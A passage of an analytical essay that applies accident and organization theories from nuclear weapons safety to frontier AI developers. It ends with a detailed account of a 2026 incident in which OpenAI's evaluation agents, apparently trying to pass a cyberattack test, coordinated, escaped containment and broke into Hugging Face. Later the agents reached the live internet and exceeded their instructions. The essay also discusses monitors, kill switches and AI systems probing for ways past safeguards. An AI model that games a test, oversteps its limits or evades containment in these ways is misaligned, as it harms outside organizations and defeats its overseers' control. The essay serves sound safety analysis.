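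Leveson and colleagues found one programme that seemed to have put safety above every other goal, the US Navy's SUBSAFE. It exists to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, and in 45 years no submarine in the programme had sunk because its hull failed. A flooded submarine can't serve its other purposes, so the Navy had little to gain by compromising on safety. Most organizations have aims that compete with safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, for example, NASA managers gave employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

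Reliability may also be the wrong target. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both worked as expected, but the designers had missed how the two would interact. Building each part more carefully would not have fixed that.

Nuclear forces are also at a disadvantage because they get very little feedback on their most important decision, how to judge a missile warning. The officers who would make that decision can rehearse it, but they have never faced a real attack. A carrier crew, by contrast, makes eight to ten thousand landings on a typical deployment and sees the result of each one within seconds.

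### When do backups help?

High-reliability theorists valued redundancy, while Perrow thought it could cause accidents. The arithmetic shows when each is right. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails with probability p, and that a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of failing (p) and a tenth of its failures have shared causes (β), joint failures are about eleven times as common as they would be with independent safeguards. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce that risk by only about 7 per cent. Cutting the share of failures with shared causes from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it more than fivefold, without any new equipment. Leveson and colleagues observe that the carriers' backups guard against isolated faults and slips, for which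 redundancy works well, but that Perrow was concerned with design errors, which a backup may share.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The paper describes three ways redundancy can backfire, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages from it.

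The first is common-mode failure, which Sagan illustrates with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if another fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. If engines seldom fail and a plane can fly on one, then compared with a single-engine plane, a plane with two engines is about 20 per cent less likely to crash and a plane with three is about 20 per cent more likely to crash. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

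A guard who helps the attackers is a similar danger. If each of ten guards has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is 9.6 per cent. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also contain a traitor more easily, because it has enough people to require that nobody works alone at a critical post. An attack from inside would then need two traitors, and the chance of at least two among the ten is only 0.4 per cent. That figure again assumes independence, but one traitor might recruit another.

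Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking. A backup engine doesn't know that the other engines exist, but a guard who knows that colleagues are watching may watch less carefully. In his illustration, as Bunn reports it, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more realistic to reduce each guard's effectiveness by a percentage of its current value. The assumptions lead to very different results for the force as a whole:

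| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

No public data show which column is closest to the truth. Bunn added that more guards might raise morale, since some guards at American plants had said they would run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. He suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, though guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk. Sagan's argument is a good reason to test a guard force before enlarging it, but it doesn't show that existing forces are too large.

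The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan uses this to explain the *Challenger* launch. Four senior managers at Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. Vaughan attributed the decision to rules and an engineering culture that made the risk seem normal, but Sagan thought she had not explained why nobody pressed harder for more time. The two explanations are compatible, because a backup can help make a worn seal look acceptable.

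### How American nuclear weapons became safer

The American arsenal also had a common-mode problem. Between 1950 and 1968, more than a thousand nuclear weapons were involved in accidents or lesser incidents. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion by staying off. An engineer at Sandia, the national laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, knew of about thirty other incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved by accident.

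Officials usually put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million. Bill Stevens, who became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968, found little evidence for that figure. The figure also had no unit, and if it meant one in a million for each weapon, the chance for an arsenal of 10,000 was about one in a hundred. In 1968, after the crash at Thule, the government adopted a stricter standard that allowed a chance of no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident.

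Sandia's engineers then burned and crushed weapon parts to see what would happen. A charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity, and melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. One fire might therefore defeat several electrical safeguards at once. By 1972 the engineers had designed a barrier, rather than more switches, to keep stray current from the detonators. It opened only to a signal that an accident was very unlikely to imitate. They also made a part essential to the explosion fail in a fire before the barrier could, so that the bomb would become a dud. They recommended conventional explosives that were much harder to set off by accident.

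Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973, and the accident reports frightened him. He refused to approve any new weapon without the safety features, and the first bombs that had them entered service in 1976. He could only argue for action on the thousands of weapons already in military hands. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to Washington recommending that the armed forces refit or retire many of them.

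Some of Sandia's own managers resisted a refit because they feared it would take money from research and suggest that the laboratory had made mistakes. A general at the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratory, listened to a briefing and did nothing. The Defense Department ordered studies, while the armed services insisted that the weapons were safe and preferred to spend on new ones. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) reports that the services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents.

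In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with older nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told a closed Senate hearing that a different wind might have caused something worse than Chernobyl. The Air Force still did not refit all its older weapons. Work to refit one widely used bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of money.

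Peurifoy and his allies kept giving briefings and had reached about 5,000 people by 1990. In 1989 he persuaded a visiting senator, John Glenn, who raised the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins. Gordon Moe, who had led a critical review of weapon safety, then briefed Watkins. Moe remembers him saying that an accident would be "really embarrassing to the President". Congressional hearings and articles in the *Washington Post* followed. In June 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the last of the deficient missiles off alert bombers, 22 years after the safety standard and 18 years after the remedy.

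Sagan's theory explains this delay better than Waltz's does. Waltz was right that the United States had a strong incentive to prevent a nuclear accident. But particular organizations had to pay for a refit from their own budgets, while the danger fell on the whole country. Those organizations commissioned studies, protected their reputations and withheld information, much as Sagan would have predicted.

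The reform is harder to reconcile with Perrow's pessimism about safeguards. Sandia's engineers reduced a serious risk by redesigning weapons, without first making the arsenal simple or loosely coupled. It is hard to know how much the redesign achieved, because no American weapon had exploded accidentally under the old designs either. Serious accidents fell sharply after 1968, but probably in part because bombers stopped routinely flying with nuclear weapons aboard.

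High-reliability theory fits the engineers better than the institutions around them. Peurifoy's group was preoccupied with failure, studied near-accidents and rigorously tested its assumptions, while for many years the leaders above it did not put safety first. The group's authority seems to have mattered as much as its habits. Safer bombs entered service within three years when Peurifoy could withhold his signature, but took sixteen when he had to persuade others. Cost explains part of that difference, because a safety device is cheaper to include in a new design than to fit to a bomb already in service.

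## Do the assumptions of either theory fit an AI developer?

The officials who delayed Peurifoy's refit at least worked for a country that would have suffered from an accident, since many of the bombs were at American bases. Waltz assumed that whoever causes a disaster also suffers from it. He also assumed that the disaster is obvious to everyone, that people can judge the danger in advance, and that one authority decides what to do. None of these assumptions fully holds for a frontier AI developer.

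### Is the danger obvious?

Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but the belief that an AI system could escape its developers' control and cause a comparable disaster still rests largely on argument, and informed people disagree about it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, but they reject questions about catastrophes from hypothetical future systems because they think these draw attention away from how risk arises in real ones. They know a good deal about how technology fails, so their doubts don't come from ignorance of accidents.

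A decisive advance in AI might also go unrecognized at first. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda notes that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts still argued about whether a bomb had caused them.

Waltz could reply that leaders need only take the danger seriously. Barkett and colleagues concede that people who work on AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that some developers publicly warn about their own technology. That awareness matters, but a developer about to release a model has usually seen its earlier releases end without catastrophe, whereas a leader considering an attack on a nuclear state faces weapons that another government has prepared for that case.

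### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion by releasing a new model, but the release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The developer can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth.

| | The world | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss | $100 billion | $1 billion |
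| Gain from the release | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected result | $90 billion worse off | $9 billion better off |

The company therefore releases the model. The table counts only the company's earnings as a benefit. If customers' gains brought the total above $100 billion, the release would be good for the world too, but the company has no need to find out, because those gains don't affect its own calculation. With these figures, the company profits from any release whose chance of disaster is below 1 in 100, while the world benefits only if the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

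A court would have to be able to take $10 trillion from the company, ten times what it has, to make it hold back at 1 in 1,000. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the law of nuclear power, notes that a company's solvency usually limits its liability in practice. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), creates no new liability for harm. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the developers' position as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

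The problem would largely disappear if accidents hurt only the people who use a technology. Passengers stop flying if planes become too dangerous, and those who keep flying are on average better off despite the crashes. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if the harm falls mainly on non-users, as it would with a virus that escaped from a laboratory. The more dangerous a technology is, the less reason anyone has to build it, but rivalry weakens that restraint. The United States accepted the risk of flying nuclear-armed bombers because it wanted forces ready for war. When one crashed near Thule, it left plutonium on the territory of Denmark, which had declared itself free of nuclear weapons.

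The example also leaves out the developers' own lives. If loss of control killed everyone, a company's founders would lose far more than their shares, and Waltz would expect this to make them more careful. Competition weakens that incentive. Suppose five developers each plan a release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. A developer that holds back gives up all its earnings and lowers the combined risk only from about 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Restraint usually protects a nuclear state more, because not attacking its rival removes the main reason for retaliation.

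### Bad incentives or bad organization?

Nobody in the example makes a mistake. The company knows the odds, acts as a single decision-maker and chooses the most profitable option, like the "amoral calculator" that Vaughan contrasted with NASA's managers. Sagan was concerned with a different kind of failure, which can happen even when the company would suffer all the damage itself.

If the same developer could be made to pay the full $100 trillion, it would have the right incentive, but it could still act on a wrong estimate of the risk. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, it would cancel the release. But suppose the safety team's estimate passes through several managers with a deadline to meet, and the board hears that the chance is 1 in 100,000. The expected loss now appears to be $1 billion, so the board approves the release in good faith.

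Kroll and colleagues report that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. It had a strong reason to avoid its own failure, but the people inside it were under pressure to produce short-term profits.

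Removing competition would not be enough either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that NASA launched *Challenger* without a competitor to beat. Its managers were under schedule pressure, which an organization can create for itself. The two failures can also reinforce each other, because a company that expects to pay little for a disaster has little reason to pay for an honest estimate of the risk.

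### Can anyone measure the risk in advance?

In Waltz's theory, leaders do not need precise estimates because a few warheads could destroy a few cities. Nuclear inspectors also have a threshold to work with, the "significant quantity" of uranium or plutonium that matters for making a bomb. Panda sees no such threshold for AI. Computing power is the usual candidate, but a model's abilities also depend on its data, design and training methods, so a company cannot use computing power alone to measure how dangerous a model is.

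Tests help, but models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Developers also do much of their testing shortly before release. *The Conscience Fallacy* reports that the evaluation group METR argues this is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use.

Even a simple machine can cause harm that its assessors did not imagine. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) devised a method for scoring an AI system's risks before it fails, and applied the method to a robot vacuum cleaner. They estimated that a malicious controller could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They added a footnote because a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

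Experience accumulates too slowly to replace such judgements. Even if every release carried the same risk, developers would need about 3,000 releases without disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per release was below 1 in 1,000, and in fact each new model differs from the last.

### Who decides?

When a chief executive cancels a release, a company may look more like Waltz's single actor than a government does. But other people make many of the decisions that affect safety. Different teams train, test and sell the model, and customers connect it to their own systems. Williams and Yampolskiy note that the owner, operator, manufacturer and designer of an AI system may all share responsibility for the harm it does. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

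Governments have less control over advanced AI than they had over the bomb. States have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programmes, but private firms build and distribute most advanced AI systems and the chips they run on. A president who badly wanted caution would have to persuade or compel several companies, and each company would then have to carry out the decision.

### Complexity and coupling in AI systems

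Perrow's theory does not depend on who is harmed by an accident, so it might fit AI where Waltz's does not. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, gave four reasons to expect normal accidents even from AI systems with narrow uses. The systems are opaque and can act too fast for people to intervene. Their trainers and operators have aims besides safety, and competition pushes them to deploy barely tested systems. Only opacity and speed bear directly on Perrow's two properties. The other two reasons concern incentives and organizations, so evidence for them would not confirm his theory.

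Maas also described loosely coupled cases, such as a court using an algorithm to help decide sentences, where people have time to look for errors before acting on the output. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed the AI of the time on Perrow's grid as complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change. Coupling depends on what people connect a model to, so its tightness differs between training a model, letting the model act as an agent and building an industry on it.

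Training is complex but usually loosely coupled. Bianchi and colleagues illustrate the complexity with machine translation, which older programs did in separate steps that engineers could check one by one. A single neural network now does the whole job, without those intermediate steps to check. The coupling is usually loose because engineers can stop a training run and restart it from a saved copy. A faulty model also does little harm while it stays isolated, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out and compromised outside systems.

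Perrow's theory fits AI agents much better. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, often using other software or working with other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that are individually safe do not necessarily form a safe system. Agents also leave little time to intervene. If an agent takes one action a second and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem, the agent will have taken 600 actions by then.

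Copies of the same model tend to share its faults. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists similarity between agents as one reason that bad patterns spread quickly among them. Similarity also makes one agent less useful as a check on another, because a fault they share can cause both to fail (common-mode failure).

People can loosen the coupling by requiring approval before an action takes effect, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for this. The screen works only if someone reads it critically. Maas cites the Patriot missile units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as a warning about operators who trust automation by habit.

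Shared infrastructure is tightly coupled but not always complex in Perrow's sense. In 2024, a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed millions of computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. An AI provider that serves thousands of businesses could cause a similar failure with one bad update. Engineers could probably trace the cause quickly, however, so the failure would resemble a dam failure more than Three Mile Island. Dependence on a few providers also matters to loss of control, because a developer will hesitate to switch off a misbehaving model if hospitals and power companies cannot work without it.

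Developers' safeguards themselves add complexity. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a systems engineering method for finding unsafe actions and the conditions that produce them. It points out that a model's safety depends on how input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures work together. The combination can fail even when each part passes its own test.

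This makes normal accidents plausible without showing how likely they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably calls for anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to identify the interactions that matter. Both Maas and Bianchi et al. argue mostly from general properties instead.

Many safety engineers are also more hopeful than Perrow. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a key belief in their field is that people can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they learn from near misses. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards behind *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island beforehand but did not act on them. Their paper also cites Perrow on disasters that arise from unforeseen interactions. Both kinds of accident happen. Simplifying a system reduces unforeseen interactions, but dealing with a known hazard requires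 someone with the authority to act on it.

### The organizations around the models

Dietterich applied high-reliability theory to AI in 2018 and concluded that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk settings where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. He compared two uses of face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. Staff there could check each alarm carefully, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing a possibly armed suspect could not. Whether the organization can become highly reliable is a sensible test for one that uses AI for a known purpose. A frontier developer finds the test harder to apply because it sells a general-purpose model to customers whose organizations it has never seen.

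Williams and Yampolskiy drew on work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who had reconciled Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory partly through the idea of practical drift. People gradually adapt written procedures to make daily work easier, and different units stop coordinating closely. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that the units are out of practice at.

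Industrial categories fit AI awkwardly, as Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring method shows. The method estimates the scale of possible harm partly from how much energy a system uses or produces, and it puts computers in the same low-energy class as household appliances. Even a very poorly understood system in that class scores only medium for damage. An analyst can get a higher score by assessing a power plant that the AI controls, but the method has no good way to score an AI that does its damage through other software.

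Barkett and colleagues turned from the systems to the companies that build them. They took four mechanisms from research on the normalization of deviance and looked for each one in AI development:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. A developer in a race may ask for proof that a model is dangerous when it should ask for evidence that the model is safe.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe.
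- Structural secrecy keeps information from decision-makers without anyone having to hide it. Safety researchers and product managers work in separate groups, and a warning may never reach the person who approves a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs as regulators come to rely on the companies they supervise. AI developers largely write their own safety rules and judge whether they have met them.

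Boeing's 737 MAX is their clearest case of failed oversight. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design and added software that could push the aircraft's nose down to compensate. It later gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

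Barkett and colleagues chose the 737 MAX, *Challenger* and Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to disaster. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem because they picked organizations with good records. Pressure and poor communication are also common in organizations that never have a catastrophe, so a fair test would have to include those organizations.

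Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that the evidence is complete only after a disaster. When a developer revises its safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a more capable model requires, the change might reflect something the company has learned, or it might be a step towards accepting more risk. They suggest checking what tends to come before such revisions. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety findings, while those that reflect the normalization of risk should follow competitors' moves. Researchers could check this with public documents, but new findings and rival releases often arrive in the same month, which makes it hard to tell which one prompted a revision.

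They also admit that an engineer can inspect a worn O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether strange behaviour by an AI model is a warning. They treat companies and governments as much the same, although the two answer to different people. They have good grounds to say that the conditions for normalization exist at AI developers, but they have not shown that normalization is under way.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

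*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has countless civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that software is harder to detect than nuclear material. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Nuclear theory supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, and past failures serve as warnings. One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Bold proposals from that era also make it easier to discuss bold ones now.

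That is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it isn't enough to support a prediction. Waltz expected nuclear states to be careful for particular reasons, and his prediction applies to AI developers only as far as those reasons do. Sagan's reasons apply more easily because large companies also have routines, rival departments and employees with careers to protect.

Commercial use gives AI developers a reason to release their models, but it also helps them find faults. A nuclear arsenal can deter while it sits in storage, but a company earns nothing from a model it never releases. Once a model is released, millions of users quickly expose its ordinary faults. Nuclear forces never had that kind of feedback on their most important decision, whether to launch. User feedback helps much less with rare failures, or with faults that appear only when a model has more power than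 its users normally give it.

AI products also change much faster than bombs. Peurifoy struggled for years to get safety devices into old weapons, while an AI developer can put a fix into its next model within months. But the air traffic controllers and carrier crews in the Berkeley studies became reliable by learning nearly everything about fairly stable systems. AI developers have to start learning again with each new model, before they fully understand the previous one.

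The largest difference is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, may act on its own and look for a way past its safeguards. Accident theory mostly assumes that faults combine by chance. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend treating even moderately capable goal-seeking systems as weak human adversaries. Suppose two safeguards fail together once in 10,000 attempts. A system that made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and one that learned from its failures would have a better chance.

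The closest nuclear parallel to an untrustworthy model is Sagan's guard who secretly helps the attackers. The United States vets the people who work with nuclear weapons, and Bunn's rule against working alone adds a second check. A developer that uses one copy of a model to watch another gets much less protection, because whatever makes the first copy untrustworthy is probably in the second too.

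## What have accidents with AI shown at developers and in government hands?

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI got past the company's safeguards and attacked other organizations. OpenAI took twelve days to find out. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody died and the agents obtained only limited data, so by nuclear standards this was a minor accident. But OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff had seen and done, which makes it possible to compare both theories with events inside a frontier developer.

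### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. In an effort to pass the test, agents that should have worked separately and offline communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes several earlier moments when staff might have realized that something was wrong:

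| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an internal team saw an agent exchange messages with others and reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts were unaware of the messages and what they meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
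| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the faults they had found and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |

OpenAI, the customer that had enquired on 17 July, was also the source of the break-in, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 19 July another alert went off, this time because agents were tampering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

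OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the address.

### How the warnings got lost

Much of this fits organization theory. The team that saw the odd behaviour in May and the leaders who ran the July response knew different parts of what had happened, though nothing in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that anyone hid anything. Barkett and colleagues would call this structural secrecy. The July responders also found a kind of problem they knew how to solve, a hole in the software. They closed it and told the software's maker, but they had not yet understood the significance of agents looking for such holes.

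Limited attention played a part too, as Simon and March would have predicted. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on its largest training runs and on models its own staff used, because it thought those carried the most risk. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Perrow made much the same defence of the engineers who neglected the memo before Three Mile Island. The defence is reasonable for 27 June, because security teams dismiss many alerts, and outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff judged badly without knowing how many similar alerts proved harmless. It is a poor defence of what happened in July, because staff had confirmed a serious compromise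 of their own systems by the 5th and the tests were running again two days later.

Perrow's theory fits only in part. Parts of the system interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and a service meant to limit the agents' contact with the internet helped them reach it. But two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in, so the system was not tightly coupled for most of this time. Events moved quickly only at the end. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that most joined soon after they learned of it.

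Some of the hazards were also familiar. OpenAI had known for a decade that models find unintended ways to score well. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Testers could have removed those tasks, or limited the time agents spent on them, without foreseeing an attack on another company.

### Disclosure and outside review

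OpenAI's conduct after 20 July compares well with the nuclear record. It announced its role within a day and published its technical report five weeks later. At Malmstrom in 1962 someone altered the evidence, and the American public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 for 32 years.

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions while the investigation continued. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, thought the first announcement was more publicity than apology. Even so, a company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to have published the decision of 27 June, which no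 outsider knew about.

Candour can also expose a developer to legal scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Investigators need such powers when a company has been careless. But another developer might conclude from the subpoena that it is safer to write less down.

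OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The three researchers (Wijk and colleagues) took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

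Their review mostly covered 7–13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. It is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides very little evidence about why staff let the tests continue, for which the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

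Some outsiders investigated without OpenAI's permission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction on 25 September. OpenAI replied that their findings matched activity it was already investigating.

### The two pauses

The most expensive response was a pause in training, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited both the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

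One new rule is directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike NASA before *Challenger*, OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as a high-reliability theorist would. It is unclear whether staff will obey the rule a few days before a major release.

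On 20 September the safeguards failed again when an agent that should have searched only a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough.

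OpenAI noticed much sooner this time than in July, when eleven days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that exposed them. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch failed.

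OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it had disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

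So OpenAI had become much better at detecting an escape but had not yet learned to prevent one. Similarly, test data entered NORAD's live system again in March 1980, four months after the major false alarm. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect AI agents to cause similar incidents as they become more capable, even with stronger security controls.

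In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also embedded four outside groups, including METR, in the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. These reforms address the summer's failures fairly directly, but they are too new to have much of a record.

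The pauses offer some support for deterrence optimism. OpenAI gave up weeks of work despite fierce competition, though no law required it to. But fear of an accident had not stopped the tests in June or early July, when stopping would have set the company back much less. OpenAI became careful after it had seen the danger itself, whereas Waltz's argument depends on people being careful beforehand.

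### Employees who warned

Some employees had been worried well before the break-in. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two of them told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

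Reporters looked for these warnings after an accident, and warnings that no accident follows rarely get reported. Complaints about security are also common in large companies. But the two emails deserve more weight than a routine complaint because they identified a specific weakness, poor monitoring during tests, which OpenAI later admitted and fixed.

A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story. Citing employees, the summary also says that Brockman and the chief information security officer make most day-to-day security decisions and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved. This is a normal way to run a company, but it means that Altman's fear of a catastrophe, however strong, protects the tests only if it influences the people who schedule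 them.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, compares the affair to the Ford Pinto. The comparison would hold if executives had understood the danger and accepted it for the money. The published exchange shows that they put the schedule first, but not what they believed about the risk. They may have thought the tests were safe, as NASA's managers thought the launch was.

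That summer OpenAI also dissolved the team responsible for tracking catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary. Spreading the work might bring safety staff closer to the engineers, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

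### Dismissals and resignations

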